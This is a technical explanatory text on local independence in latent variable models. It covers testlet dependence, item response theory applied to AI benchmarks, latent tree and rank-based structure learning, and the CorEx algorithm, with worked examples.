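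Merging dependent items into one item with a combined score is a common remedy. For the Danish ratings, Christensen and colleagues found that it fitted better and preserved more information than deleting items. Another remedy adds latents. A bifactor model gives each group of items, such as the questions on one reading passage, a latent of its own and replaces aᵢ(Λ − bᵢ) with

aᵢΛ + sᵢΛ_g − dᵢ,

where Λ_g is the latent for group g, sᵢ is the item's slope on it, and dᵢ sets the difficulty. Λ_g might be prior knowledge of the passage's subject. Local independence then has to hold given Λ and all the Λ_g together. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* describes the testlet model as a special case in which, within each group, the slopes sᵢ are proportional to the discriminations aᵢ.

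### The cost of ignoring it

Reliability is the share of the variance in the total score that comes from Λ. For the four school tests without the shared passage, reliability is 0.749, and Cronbach's alpha, the most common estimate of it, is 0.742. The shared passage lowers reliability to 0.725 because it adds variance unrelated to Λ, but it raises alpha to 0.761 because alpha's formula attributes all correlation between tests to a common factor. Estimation is less of a problem when the model is right. In simulations of a correct one-factor model with 100 people and four items, *Psychometric Tests* (2026) finds that maximum likelihood misses a true reliability of 0.7 by only 0.002 on average.

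Local dependence also biases estimates of the items' parameters. Robitzsch (2024), in *Pairwise Likelihood Estimation of the 2PL Model with Locally Dependent Item Responses*, simulated 12-item tests with the items in pairs or in groups of four. Residual correlations within groups were 0, up to 0.35, or up to 0.7. Samples had 500 to 2,000 people, and each condition had at least 2,000 simulated datasets. Methods that assumed local independence gave strongly biased discriminations whenever there was dependence, and their confidence intervals missed the true values too often. Fitting only pairs of items from different groups removed nearly all the bias in large samples. When the items were locally independent, leaving out the within-group pairs made the estimated discriminations 2.7% more variable with paired items and 10.1% more variable with groups of four.

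Robitzsch then compared the methods on real tests. For 328 Austrian students who answered 12 questions on three reading passages, the average discrimination was 1.241 with the method that ignored the passages and 0.983 with the method that excluded pairs of questions from the same passage. An item with discrimination a has Fisher information a²/4 about ability at its own difficulty, so an item with the higher value appears 59% more informative than one with the lower, and the ability estimates look more precise than they are. On a reading test from the international PISA survey, both methods gave an average of 1.518. Robitzsch cautions against exaggerating the harm, because the bias shrinks as a test gains more groups of questions of the same size.

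Ignoring dependence among grouped items can still matter when a test is used to decide who passes. *Impacts of Local Item Dependence of Testlet Items with the Multistage Tests* simulates exams in which earlier answers determine the later blocks of questions. Ignoring the dependence made both ability estimates and pass–fail decisions less accurate. The strength of the dependence, the share of grouped items and the length of the test had substantial effects, but the position of the grouped items mattered little.

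### Local independence in AI benchmarks

Researchers now apply the same models to AI benchmarks, treating language models as the test takers and benchmark questions as the items. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted a three-parameter model with one ability to five benchmarks, using 3,467 to 4,680 language models per benchmark. The share of question pairs with a Q3 more than 0.20 above the average ranged from 0.2% for GSM8K, which tests mathematics, to 2.1% for TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy. They attribute the excess to shared templates or topics and conclude that local independence holds reasonably well.

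Their average Q3 values, 0.002 to 0.011, only weakly support this, because on a long test the way abilities are estimated pushes the average towards zero whether or not the items are dependent. The shares of flagged pairs are more informative, but even a small share can be many pairs. The 627 questions they kept from TruthfulQA form about 196,000 pairs, so 2.1% would be over 4,000.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses local independence to find faulty questions. If answers to different questions are related only through ability, and a more able model is more likely to get each question right, then no two questions can be negatively correlated. A question that strong models tend to miss and weak ones get right is therefore worth checking, because its answer key may be wrong.

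### Can enough factors explain anything?

A sceptic can object that local independence cannot be refuted, because a researcher who finds leftover dependence can always add another factor. With ten tests, a six-factor model has 55 free parameters after allowing for rotation, as many as there are variances and covariances, which leaves no degrees of freedom for testing the model. In latent class analysis, a researcher can likewise assign a separate class to every pattern of answers, which makes the latent variable a full copy of the observed data.

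Parsimony answers part of the objection. Noventa and colleagues give the traditional definition of a test's dimension as the smallest number of latents that achieves local independence. Although some number of abilities can explain almost any test, the claim that one ability is enough can easily turn out false. One weakness they point out is that the definition counts a trivial factor as much as a major one.

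Penalizing parameters only partly prevents trivial factors. The Bayesian information criterion, a common score for comparing models, in effect penalizes each parameter by ½ log₂ N bits for a sample of N people. On a questionnaire with 12 yes/no items, another class adds 13 parameters. With 1,000 people, the extra class is worth adding only if it lowers the residual dependence by at least 0.065 bits. With 100,000 people, 0.001 bits is enough, so in a large survey the criterion can favor adding classes that explain almost nothing.

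A stricter test is whether the extra factors still help on new data. *Diagnosing Ceiling Effects and Unstable Nonlinearity in Short Ordinal Scales* compares four models of a seven-item scale from the TIMSS 2023 school survey, including a bifactor model and one that lets three items' residuals correlate. Because both of these are more flexible than a plain two-factor model, the paper also fits each model to a random half of the children and checks how well it predicts the correlations in the other half. A factor that captured only chance patterns in the first half would not improve these predictions.

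A model can also have more latent factors than the data can support. TinyBenchmarks, an earlier item response analysis of AI benchmarks, estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 language models. Li and colleagues found that its model had severe misfit on all five benchmarks, whereas their own, which estimated one ability from thousands of language models, had an acceptable or good fit on each.

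Neither parsimony nor new data can settle whether the leftover dependence comes from another latent factor or from a direct link between items. Someone who can walk several miles can also walk one, so questions about the two distances remain dependent given general fitness, even with no second trait involved. A researcher could still add a "walking" factor and fit the answers well. Noventa and colleagues cite a result by Edward Ip that models with several latent variables are empirically indistinguishable from models with one latent variable and direct links between items. In the school example, the extra 0.15 between reading and history could likewise come from a factor that only those two tests share or from pupils reusing in one test what they worked out in the other.

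## Learning trees and hierarchies of latent variables

Factor analysts usually choose how many latents to fit and then look for leftover dependence. Other methods work out from the data how many latents there are and which observables depend on each. For the four school tests, the six correlations are enough to determine both. A single factor can't fit them, but two latents, one for vocabulary and grammar and one for reading and history, fit them exactly.

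### Latent trees and additive distances

A latent tree is a network of observables and latents in which exactly one path joins any two variables, and each variable is independent of the rest given its neighbours. If all the observables are leaves, they have no residual dependence once all the latents are known.

Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, set conditions that exclude trivial trees. The variables must all be scalar Gaussians or all be discrete with the same number of values. Otherwise, a single latent with enough values could copy all the observables. Each latent also needs at least three neighbours, because deleting a latent with only two and joining its neighbours directly would not change the distribution of the observables. Neighbours must be dependent, but not perfectly so. Under these conditions, the pairwise distributions of the observables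 determine the tree uniquely, a result Choi and colleagues credit to Judea Pearl.

To find the tree, they convert correlations into distances:

d(i,j) = −log|ρᵢⱼ|,

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between variables i and j. In a Gaussian tree, the correlation between two variables is the product of the correlations along the path that joins them. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so distances add up along a path like the lengths of roads. Mutual information doesn't add up in this way. The same formula works for yes/no variables, and a version with determinants of probability tables covers variables with more values.

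With natural logarithms, the school tests have these distances:

| Pair | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, grammar | 0.56 | 0.580 |
| Vocabulary, reading | 0.48 | 0.734 |
| Vocabulary, history | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Grammar, reading | 0.42 | 0.868 |
| Grammar, history | 0.35 | 1.050 |
| Reading, history | 0.45 | 0.799 |

There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs, and for each we add the two within-pair distances. Pairing vocabulary with grammar and reading with history gives 1.38, while both other divisions give 1.78. In a tree where Λ1 joins vocabulary and grammar and Λ2 joins reading and history, the paths within the correct pairs never cross the edge between Λ1 and Λ2, while those in each wrong pairing cross it twice. The correct pairing therefore has the smallest sum, and half the gap between the sums, 0.203, is the length of that edge, so the two latents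 correlate at 0.82. If all three sums were equal, one latent would be enough. If the two largest differed, no tree would fit.

The same distances give the lengths of the remaining edges. The path from vocabulary to Λ1 has length ½(0.580 + 0.734 − 0.868) = 0.223, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. Grammar correlates 0.7 with Λ1, reading correlates 0.73 with Λ2, and history correlates 0.61 with Λ2.

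Λ1 is the single factor from before, since its correlations with the four tests are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Reading and history still have 0.035 bits of residual dependence given Λ1 alone, but none given both latents.

### Recursive grouping

With many observables there are far too many trees to try each one, and Choi and colleagues note that finding the maximum-likelihood latent tree is NP-hard. Their recursive grouping algorithm builds the tree from the leaves inward instead. It relies on a test for siblings, which are leaves with the same parent. For a pair i and j and any other variable k, compute

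Φ = d(i,k) − d(j,k).

If i and j are siblings, their paths to k are identical beyond their parent, so Φ is the same for every k. For vocabulary and grammar, Φ is −0.13 whether k is reading or history. For vocabulary and reading, Φ is −0.29 when k is grammar and 0.12 when k is history, so these two are not siblings. If Φ equals d(i,j) for every k, then i is a leaf and j is its parent.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

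1. Compute Φ for every pair of active variables, which at the start are all the observables.
2. Put siblings, and any observed parent they have, into families.
3. Give each family without an observed parent a new latent h as its parent. The distance from a child i to h is ½(d(i,j) + Φ), where j is a sibling, and subtracting it from i's other distances gives those of h.
4. Replace each family with its parent and return to step 1. Stop when one or two variables are left, and join them if there are two.

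Given exact distances, this method recovers every tree that meets the conditions. Its running time grows as the fourth power of the number of observables in the worst case, which is a long chain.

A faster variant starts from a Chow–Liu tree, which connects the observables without latents and approximates their joint distribution at least as well as any other such tree. For Gaussian variables, it is also the tree with the smallest total distance. For the school tests, this tree is the chain grammar–vocabulary–reading–history. The variant then applies recursive grouping to one interior variable and its neighbours at a time. Grouping grammar, vocabulary and reading adds Λ1 as their common neighbour. Grouping reading, history and Λ1 then adds Λ2, which completes the tree. This works because the Chow–Liu tree is the latent tree with each latent merged into the observable closest to it, and the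 local groupings undo the mergers.

### How much data a tree needs

Distances estimated from a sample don't satisfy these equalities exactly, so Choi and colleagues accept two variables as siblings if Φ varies by less than a threshold. They also discard long distances, because their estimates are unreliable. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of a distance is about 0.05 when the correlation is 0.5, but about 0.5 when the correlation is 0.06, as it is between variables separated by four edges with correlations of 0.5 each.

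They prove that both algorithms are consistent, meaning that the probability of a wrong tree goes to zero as the sample grows. To keep that probability below η with m observables, it is enough to have

n > C log(m/∛η)

samples, for some constant C. Going from 100 observables to 10,000 less than doubles the bound. But the bound assumes that the number of steps from any latent to its nearest observable stays fixed as m grows. *Robustifying Algorithms of Learning Latent Trees with Vector Variables* (2021) describes this assumption as "rather restrictive" and gives a bound for a wider class of trees.

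In simulations with edge correlations between 0.2 and 0.8, recursive grouping recovered a tree with 2 latents and 80 observables exactly in all 200 runs from only 1,000 samples. For a chain of 78 latents with 80 observables, the Chow–Liu variant was much more accurate than recursive grouping and about a hundred times as fast. None of the methods did well on a tree with two layers of latents.

Real data need not come from a tree. Choi and colleagues modelled the monthly returns of 84 large American companies from 1990 to 2007, scoring each tree by the Bayesian information criterion, on a scale where higher is better. A Chow–Liu tree without latents scored −13,547. Recursive grouping alone found 12 latents and scored lower, at −14,300. The best tree had 29 latents and scored −12,294. They built it by starting from the Chow–Liu tree and applying neighbour joining, a method from evolutionary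 biology that repeatedly pairs two neighbouring variables under a new latent. Many of its latents correspond to industries. For example, one has Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile below it, and another has Microsoft, Apple and IBM.

They also analysed which of 100 words appeared in each of 16,242 newsgroup posts. A version of the algorithm that adds latents only while the score improves found 26 latents, several of which matched recognisable topics such as sports, computing and medicine. A latent class model with a single latent of 16 values scored better than any tree, but it partly overfitted the sample. When they fitted the models to half the posts, it did 0.46 bits per post better than the neighbour-joining tree on that half and 0.16 bits worse on the other half.

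### From tetrads to ranks

The comparison of distances can also be written without logarithms. If Λ1 and Λ2 separate vocabulary and grammar from reading and history, then

ρ(V,R) × ρ(G,H) = ρ(V,H) × ρ(G,R),

where the letters are the initials of the tests. Both sides are 0.168. This is a tetrad constraint, and it means that the table of correlations between the two pairs, with rows (0.48, 0.40) and (0.42, 0.35), has rank one.

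*Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) presents a procedure that uses such constraints to find groups of observables that become independent given a single latent cause. The procedure then looks for causal relations among the latents, which need not form a tree. The paper proves that the procedure is correct in the limit of large samples, assuming that all relations are linear, no observable causes a latent, and independences in the data reflect the causal graph rather than a coincidental cancellation. Methods of this kind typically also need each latent to have three observables with no other parent.

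Ranks above one carry information too. Suppose k latents account for all the dependence between two groups of observables, A and B, and all relations are linear. Then the table of covariances between the groups is

Σ_AB = L_A Cov(Λ) L_Bᵀ,

where L_A and L_B contain the loadings. The middle matrix is k by k, so the rank of Σ_AB is at most k. Huang, Low and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, show that in the hierarchies they consider, the rank equals the smallest number of latents that separate the groups, as long as each group has more members than that. In the school example, the correlations between {vocabulary, reading} and {grammar, history} have rank two, because separating these pairs takes both latents.

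This allows structures that a tree excludes. An observable can have several latent parents, several latents can act together on the same group, and more than one path can join two variables. Huang and colleagues measure only the leaves and search in three phases:

1. Test groups of variables against all the rest. If the covariances have rank k, lower than the size of the group, add k latents as the group's parents and put them in its place. Begin with k = 1 and raise it only when no more groups turn up. Later tests need covariances for the new latents, and the observables below them stand in for this purpose.
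2. Correct false groups. Three observables with separate parents can look like the children of two shared latents if the search tests them before it has found the latents nearby. Regrouping them with the siblings and grandparents of the false latents repairs this.
3. Test which latents have direct links, and work out the direction of those links where the ranks determine it.

The search requires each set of k latents to have at least k + 1 pure children, which are variables with no parents outside the set, and another k + 1 neighbours. The pure children may themselves be latent. Under these and some further conditions on the graph, the search recovers the hierarchy in the limit of large samples, except for the direction of some links and a few differences that leave every rank unchanged.

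Huang and colleagues simulated linear data with Gaussian noise and counted a group as recovered only if every member was right.

| True structure | Samples | Groups of observables recovered | All groups recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy beyond a tree | 2,000 | 70% | 60% |
| Hierarchy beyond a tree | 10,000 | 86% | 73% |
| Tree | 2,000 | 89% | 79% |
| Tree | 10,000 | 100% | 89% |

On the hierarchies with 10,000 samples, a search for groups with a single latent variable recovered 12% of all groups, and the Chow–Liu variant of recursive grouping recovered none. Even on trees, that variant recovered only 9%, although a group counts as not recovered if even one variable is misplaced.

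Researchers have since applied rank searches to questionnaires and extended them to samples affected by selection. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) divides questionnaire items into groups, then uses rank tests to add latents within each group. It includes each new latent in later tests, so that the search can also add a latent parent for it. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) handles samples restricted to certain people, such as students who passed an entrance exam. Selection creates dependence among the observables that no latent causes, and ordinary rank constraints don't account for it. The paper generalises the constraints to include this dependence and proves that a one-factor model remains identifiable.

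### Discrete and nonlinear hierarchies

Covariances capture only linear relations, so counting latents when relations are nonlinear requires a different quantity. In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the joint probability table of two groups of discrete variables. They prove that the table's non-negative rank, the smallest number of column-times-row tables without negative entries that add up to the full table, equals the smallest number of joint values that a set of latents separating the two groups can have. Two yes/no latents, for instance, give a rank of four. This result extends Kocaoglu and colleagues' rank argument from a single latent to a whole hierarchy. In practice, Kong and colleagues substitute ordinary rank tests because non-negative rank takes a lot of computation.

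Their observables are continuous, like the pixels of an image, so the method must first recover the lowest layer of discrete latents, which might be the shape of a dog's ears or eyes. They assume that the latents determine the image and that the image determines the latents. Each combination of discrete values then has its own region of possible images, with no overlap between regions. To tell individual latents apart, they require that no latent's observables are a subset of another's. Rank tests on the recovered latents then reveal higher ones, such as the breed, if each has enough children and neighbours, counted by the number of values they can take.

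They measured recovery by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are correct with the share of true links found, and equals 1 for a perfect result. On nine simulated graphs with continuous observables, their method scored 0.93 to 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for an earlier method that cannot find higher layers. On seven purely discrete graphs, their method scored 0.73 to 1. A search built for linear relations scored between 0 and 0.63.

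In *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models*, Prashant, Ng and colleagues (2024) handle continuous latents by predicting one group of observables from another and taking the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the best prediction. Each latent must have at least two pure children, and all the observables below it must be the same number of steps from it. They train a single neural network whose connections encode the graph, rather than testing groups one by one, and penalize latents with fewer than two pure children. On four small graphs with three runs each, the method scored an F1 of 0.95 to 0.97, while the next-best method on each graph scored 0.65 to 0.79.

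*Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the matrix of second derivatives of the log joint density of two groups of observables, each taken with respect to one variable from each group. The rank of this matrix is at most the number of latents separating the groups if, at any fixed value of the observables, the gradient of their log-density given the latents is linear in those latents. This condition holds exactly for some nonlinear relations, such as X = exp(Λ + noise), and approximately if the noise is low or the nonlinearity moderate. For linear Gaussian data, the rank-one case reduces to the tetrad constraints.

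Their experiments use observables with one latent parent each. Over five kinds of nonlinear relation, the average F1 for the links among the latents was 0.974, compared with 0.442 for the method of Prashant and colleagues and 0.213 for that of Silva and colleagues. The gap between the first two partly reflects whose assumptions the data satisfy, since Prashant and colleagues' method scored at least 0.95 on graphs built to its own conditions. The consistency guarantee assumes that the algorithm has already grouped the observables correctly, so it covers only the step from groups to links. On 14 economic series, the method found latents for interest rates, credit, exchange rates and the stock market, which matched the four groups that Li, Cai and colleagues had chosen the series to represent.

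### Where recovery fails

Very weak edges make distances unreliable, and very strong ones make neighbouring latents hard to tell apart. In the school example, Φ for vocabulary and reading varies by 0.41, twice the length of the edge between Λ1 and Λ2. If the two latents correlated 0.98 instead of 0.82, Φ would vary by only 0.04, which is within the error of a distance estimated from 1,000 pupils. Simulations can hide the problem of weak edges. Huang and colleagues drew every causal coefficient with a magnitude between 0.5 and 5, so their recovery rates are little evidence of how well weaker links can be recovered.

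A latent with too few children can be undetectable. Without the history test, Λ2 has only Λ1 and reading as neighbours, and a single factor fits the other three tests perfectly, so no amount of data would reveal Λ2. Statistics beyond covariances can lower the number of children required, unless the data are Gaussian. *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* (2025) uses skewness and other non-Gaussian features of linear data to identify the full causal structure among latents that have two children each, at least one of them observed. It still requires each observable to have only one latent parent.

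Mistakes also accumulate, because each new layer is built on the one below. *Unsupervised learning of transcriptional regulatory networks via latent tree graphical models* (2016) raises this concern about the many sibling tests in recursive grouping, and prefers the Chow–Liu variant for gene data because it keeps the tests local. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, the recovery rate fell from 86% to 73% when groups of latents were counted as well as groups of observables. The graphs in Li, Cai and colleagues' study averaged 0.2 wrong links with 4 latents and 1.2 with 10. Training a single network avoids committing to early groupings, but it can settle on a poor solution.

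Some patterns of dependence don't fit any tree. Suppose pupils take written and oral tests in English and mathematics. Each test loads 0.7 on a latent for its subject and 0.5 on a latent for its format, and the four latents are independent. Tests of the same subject then correlate 0.49, tests of the same format 0.25, and the others 0. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two correlations within each split gives 0.240, 0.063 and 0. In a tree the two smallest products would be equal, so no tree of Gaussian latents can produce these correlations. The hierarchy of Huang and colleagues allows two parents per test, but with only four tests the latents don't have enough pure children.

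Methods based on pairwise correlations also miss the dependence between two independent fair bits and a third that records whether they differ, since every pairwise correlation is zero and all three distances are therefore infinite. CorEx, Ver Steeg and Galstyan's method, also stacks latent variables in layers, but it scores whole groups of variables by their total correlation.

### Recovering a latent's values

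A correct structure doesn't reveal the value of each latent for each sample. Even if the school tree and all its correlations were known exactly, a pupil's four scores would leave 22% of the variance of Λ1 and 27% of the variance of Λ2 unexplained. Testing more pupils improves the estimate of the tree but doesn't change these percentages. Only more tests per pupil, or less noisy ones, would lower them.

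A few results also cover the values of the latents. *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (2023) proves that both the structure and the latents are recoverable. According to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, the theorem requires at least two pure children for each latent and no causal path between siblings, and it determines each latent up to an invertible change of scale. Kong and colleagues recover the value of each latent in the lowest layer for every image, up to renaming, but only the structure of the higher layers. For time series, *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) shows that 2L + 1 consecutive observations can determine L layers of latents. At first, this recovers only blocks of latents, not the individual latents within them.

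The 2023 theorem assumes that the latents are exact functions of the observables. Li, Cai and colleagues object that this often fails, for instance when each observable has its own noise, as each of the school tests does.

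## Correlation explanation (CorEx)

Learning a tree from pairwise distances becomes slow with thousands of observables. Ver Steeg and Galstyan designed correlation explanation, or CorEx, for data of that size. It assumes no model of how the latents produce the observables and scores a latent only by the dependence it removes:

TC(X) − TC(X|Λ) = Σ I(Xi;Λ) − I(X;Λ).

The right-hand side follows from the identity for residual dependence. TC(X) depends only on the data, so maximizing this score is the same as minimizing TC(X|Λ). The score cannot exceed TC(X).

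### Dividing the observables among latents

To exclude a copy of the data, Ver Steeg and Galstyan limit each latent to k values, two in all their experiments. Data with several sources of dependence then need several latents. Treating m latents as one big latent is impractical, because 20 two-valued latents have over a million joint values. CorEx instead divides the observables into groups, gives each group its own latent, and maximizes the sum

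Σⱼ [Σᵢ αᵢⱼ I(Xᵢ;Λⱼ) − I(X;Λⱼ)].

The weight αᵢⱼ is 1 if observable i is in the group of latent j and 0 otherwise, and each observable belongs to exactly one group. Without this one-group rule, the sum could count the same dependence twice. For example, if two latents both encoded the coin behind the three noisy sensors, they would seem to explain 1.462 bits, twice the total correlation of the sensors' reports. With the rule, the sum is a lower bound on TC(X).

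For fixed weights, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a product rule that the best latents must satisfy:

P(Λⱼ|x) = P(Λⱼ) × Πᵢ [P(Λⱼ|xᵢ) / P(Λⱼ)]^αᵢⱼ / Zⱼ(x).

Zⱼ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each observable in the group multiplies the probability of a latent value by the same factor it would if it were the only evidence. Observables with weight 0 have no effect. The search covers every possible P(Λⱼ|x), so this form follows from the objective, not from an extra assumption.

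Both sides of the rule depend on the unknown latents, so the algorithm has to iterate:

1. For every sample, pick random probabilities for the values of each latent. Draw the weights at random between ½ and 1.
2. Estimate the marginals P(Λⱼ) and P(Λⱼ|xᵢ) by averaging these probabilities over all samples, and over the samples with each value of Xi.
3. Compute I(Xᵢ;Λⱼ) from the marginals. Move αᵢⱼ towards exp(γ[I(Xᵢ;Λⱼ) − Mᵢ]), where Mᵢ is the highest mutual information that any latent has with observable i. This target is 1 for the most informative latent and lower for the others.
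4. Update P(Λⱼ|x) for every sample with the product rule.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops changing.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan move the weights 30% of the way to their targets in each round. They also raise γ as the latents become more informative, which pushes the final weights close to 0 or 1.

With a single latent and all weights equal to 1, CorEx's update procedure is the EM algorithm for a latent class model. By Bayes' rule, P(Λ|xᵢ)/P(Λ) equals P(xᵢ|Λ)/P(xᵢ), so the update that multiplies these ratios is the expectation step, and estimating the marginals is the maximization step. CorEx adds a way to divide the observables among several latents.

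### One update by hand

Suppose three sensors report on coin A and three others on an independent coin B. Each sensor is wrong 10% of the time, and we don't know which sensors watch the same coin. The total correlation of the six reports is 2 × 0.731 = 1.462 bits.

Suppose the random start leaves Λ1 more strongly related to coin A than to coin B. When a sensor reports heads, the probability that Λ1 = 1 is 0.6 if the sensor watches A and 0.55 if it watches B. Λ2 is more strongly related to B, and both latents are equally likely to be 0 or 1. Λ1 then shares 0.029 bits of information with each A sensor and 0.007 bits with each B sensor. To keep the arithmetic short, we can move the weights all the way in one step, assigning the A sensors to Λ1 and the B sensors to Λ2.

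When all three A sensors report heads, each report multiplies the probability of Λ1 = 1 by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and that of Λ1 = 0 by 0.8. This gives 0.5 × 1.2³ = 0.864 and 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256, which add up to Z = 1.12, so the new probability of Λ1 = 1 is 0.864/1.12 = 0.771. For two heads and one tails, it is 0.6. The B reports no longer affect these probabilities.

The next round starts by re-estimating the marginals. Among tosses in which a given A sensor reports heads, the other two agree with it 73% of the time, one of them does 18% of the time, and neither does 9% of the time. The average probability of Λ1 = 1 is therefore

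0.73 × 0.771 + 0.18 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.707.

For the B sensors it is exactly 0.5. One round has raised Λ1's information about each A sensor from 0.029 to 0.128 bits and removed all its information about coin B. Further rounds raise the value for the A sensors to 0.835, 0.890 and 0.899, approaching their true accuracy of 0.9. Λ2 does the same for coin B, and together the two latents explain all 1.462 bits.

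### Cost, convergence and small samples

Three hundred yes/no observables have about 10⁹⁰ joint outcomes, so nobody could estimate their joint distribution from data. CorEx works without it, storing each latent's probabilities only for the N samples in the data, plus a small table of marginals for each pair of observable and latent. With n observables and m latents, each round takes on the order of m × n × N operations, so the running time per round grows linearly with n. *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* (Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) reports a run with 20,000 observables that took about 12 minutes on a 2012 laptop.

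At convergence, the average of log₂ Zⱼ(x) over the samples equals latent j's term in the objective, so the objective's value needs no separate calculation. For coin A, Z converges to 2.92 for unanimous reports and 0.36 for split ones, and log₂ Z averages 0.731 bits.

In the same paper, Ver Steeg and Galstyan prove that if the weights stay fixed between 0 and 1, no round lowers the objective and the iterations converge to a stationary point, though not necessarily to the best solution. The proof doesn't cover changes to the weights, which can lower the objective, so Ver Steeg and Galstyan stop the algorithm after ten rounds without improvement. Gallagher and colleagues suggest restarting from several random points and keeping the run that explains the most total correlation.

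Restarts don't help with a shortage of samples. The number of samples needed to estimate any one marginal to a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of observables, but the errors add up in the objective. With N samples, the estimated mutual information between two unrelated yes/no variables averages about 0.72/N bits. Suppose we have 100 samples of 1,000 unrelated yes/no observables and split the samples in half at random. The split appears to carry about 0.0072 bits about each observable, or 7.2 bits in all, while the subtracted term I(X;Λ) is at most 1 bit. The split therefore seems to explain over 6 bits of dependence that doesn't exist. Ver Steeg and Galstyan reduce the problem by treating an observable as unrelated to its latent if their mutual information is under 5% of the smaller of their entropies. Ver Steeg also describes a version for biological data that reduces it by smoothing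 the estimated marginals.

### Stacking layers

The latents may themselves be dependent. Let Λ stand for all the latents in a layer. CorEx draws each latent separately given X, so I(X;Λ) = Σ I(X;Λⱼ) − TC(Λ), and the identity for residual dependence becomes

TC(X) = TC(X|Λ) + TC(Λ) + [Σ I(Xi;Λ) − Σ I(X;Λⱼ)].

The objective with weights is a lower bound on the bracket. Raising the bracket lowers TC(X|Λ) + TC(Λ), since the bracket and this sum add up to a fixed total. If the sum reaches zero, the latents meet Ver Steeg's condition for flipping the arrows and can serve as a generative model. If TC(Λ) is above zero, a second layer of CorEx can treat the latents as observables and look for new latents that explain their dependence. A stack of layers can serve as a generative model if every layer leaves no residual dependence in the layer below and the top latents are independent.

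Each layer's bracketed term adds to the lower bound on TC(X). Suppose the six sensors are always correct, but coin B now lands the same way as coin A 80% of the time. The total correlation is 6 − 1.722 = 4.278 bits. The first layer explains 2 bits for each coin, so the bound is 4 bits. A single latent in the second layer can explain the remaining 0.278 bits by copying Λ1, which makes the bound exact.

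There is also an upper bound for discrete data with one latent at the top. It equals the lower bound plus the uncertainty of every variable given the layer above it. Here, only coin B remains uncertain, by 0.722 bits, so the upper bound is 5 bits. The two bounds are equal only if each layer fully determines the one below. In practice, they are most useful for deciding when to stop adding layers, because a layer that barely raises the lower bound is not worth including.

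### Results on trees, questionnaires, genes and text

Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested CorEx and other clustering methods on synthetic data from a tree with eight latents under a common root. Each latent had c leaves, and each leaf showed its latent's value with probability 2/c and was otherwise blank, so an average of two leaves per latent were informative in each sample, regardless of c. The number of samples was twice the number of observables, with a minimum of 200. All the methods grouped the leaves fairly well when there were few observables, but only CorEx continued to do so as the number grew. The comparison left out latent tree algorithms, whose running time grows at least with the square of the number of observables. Ver Steeg and Galstyan also report that CorEx recovered the latents' values perfectly, but this can't hold for every sample, since all of a latent's leaves are blank about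 13% of the time.

On the personality questionnaire, CorEx sorted the fifty statements into five groups that exactly matched the five traits the questionnaire was designed to measure. No other method did, even though Ver Steeg and Galstyan set the number of groups to five for the others. Independent component analysis, which computes combinations of the observables that are as independent as possible, came closest. Ver Steeg and Galstyan attribute its errors to correlations between traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. The comparison methods they describe include k-means clustering and principal component analysis but not rotated factor analysis, the usual choice for questionnaires.

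The genetic data covered 4,170 DNA variants in 952 people from around the world. One first-layer latent factor perfectly distinguished Oceanians from everyone else, and others almost perfectly identified Native Americans, sub-Saharan Africans and gender. Second-layer factors corresponded to broader regions. Because the data had more than four times as many variants as people, chance patterns could easily have looked like structure. The match with information outside the DNA data is therefore important evidence that the structure is real.

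CorEx also found structure in 18,846 newsgroup posts using the presence and frequency of 10,000 words. Its first layer had 326 latents, one of which picked out posts from the cryptography group with 90% precision and 55% recall. But three latents perfectly identified individual authors, whose long signatures remained after footers were removed. The objective rewards strong dependence among the observables, whether or not it interests the analyst. Signatures create such dependence by repeating the same words in every post, even though they reveal little about the topic.

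Li, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation*, applied stacked CorEx to brain scans. They first tested it on six simulated signals, three independent and three linked in a chain. It scored 0.83 on purity, a measure of how well the recovered groups match the true ones, compared with 0.33 for partial correlation and 0.17 for two pairwise methods, but a test with only six signals is weak evidence. They then compared the activity of 116 brain regions in 62 cannabis users and 64 controls, and found fewer connections overall among the users. They caution that this is one small dataset and that they didn't account for variation within subjects.

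### How many latents, and which kinds of dependence

An observable alone in its group has no dependence to explain, so the best number of latents is lower than n. Surplus latents tend to end up without observables. When Ver Steeg and Galstyan gave CorEx ten latents in a simulation with five true groups, the unneeded ones were easy to recognise and discard. On the newsgroups, however, all 50 latents in the second layer were in use, so adding latents might have explained more of the dependence. Gallagher and colleagues add latents until the gain in explained total correlation becomes small.

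In their paper on hierarchies, Ver Steeg and Galstyan relax the rule of one group per observable. They let αᵢⱼ be the fraction of latent j's information about observable i that the other latents don't already provide. They estimate it by counting the samples in which observable i predicts latent j but none of the latents it predicts better. The accuracy of this estimate is unknown. In a simulation with 400 observables, 100 of which followed the sum of two hidden bits, the method correctly linked those 100 to both latents from only 100 samples. On the monthly returns of 388 large American companies, it linked the retailer Target both to department stores such as Macy's and to home-improvement chains such as Lowe's.

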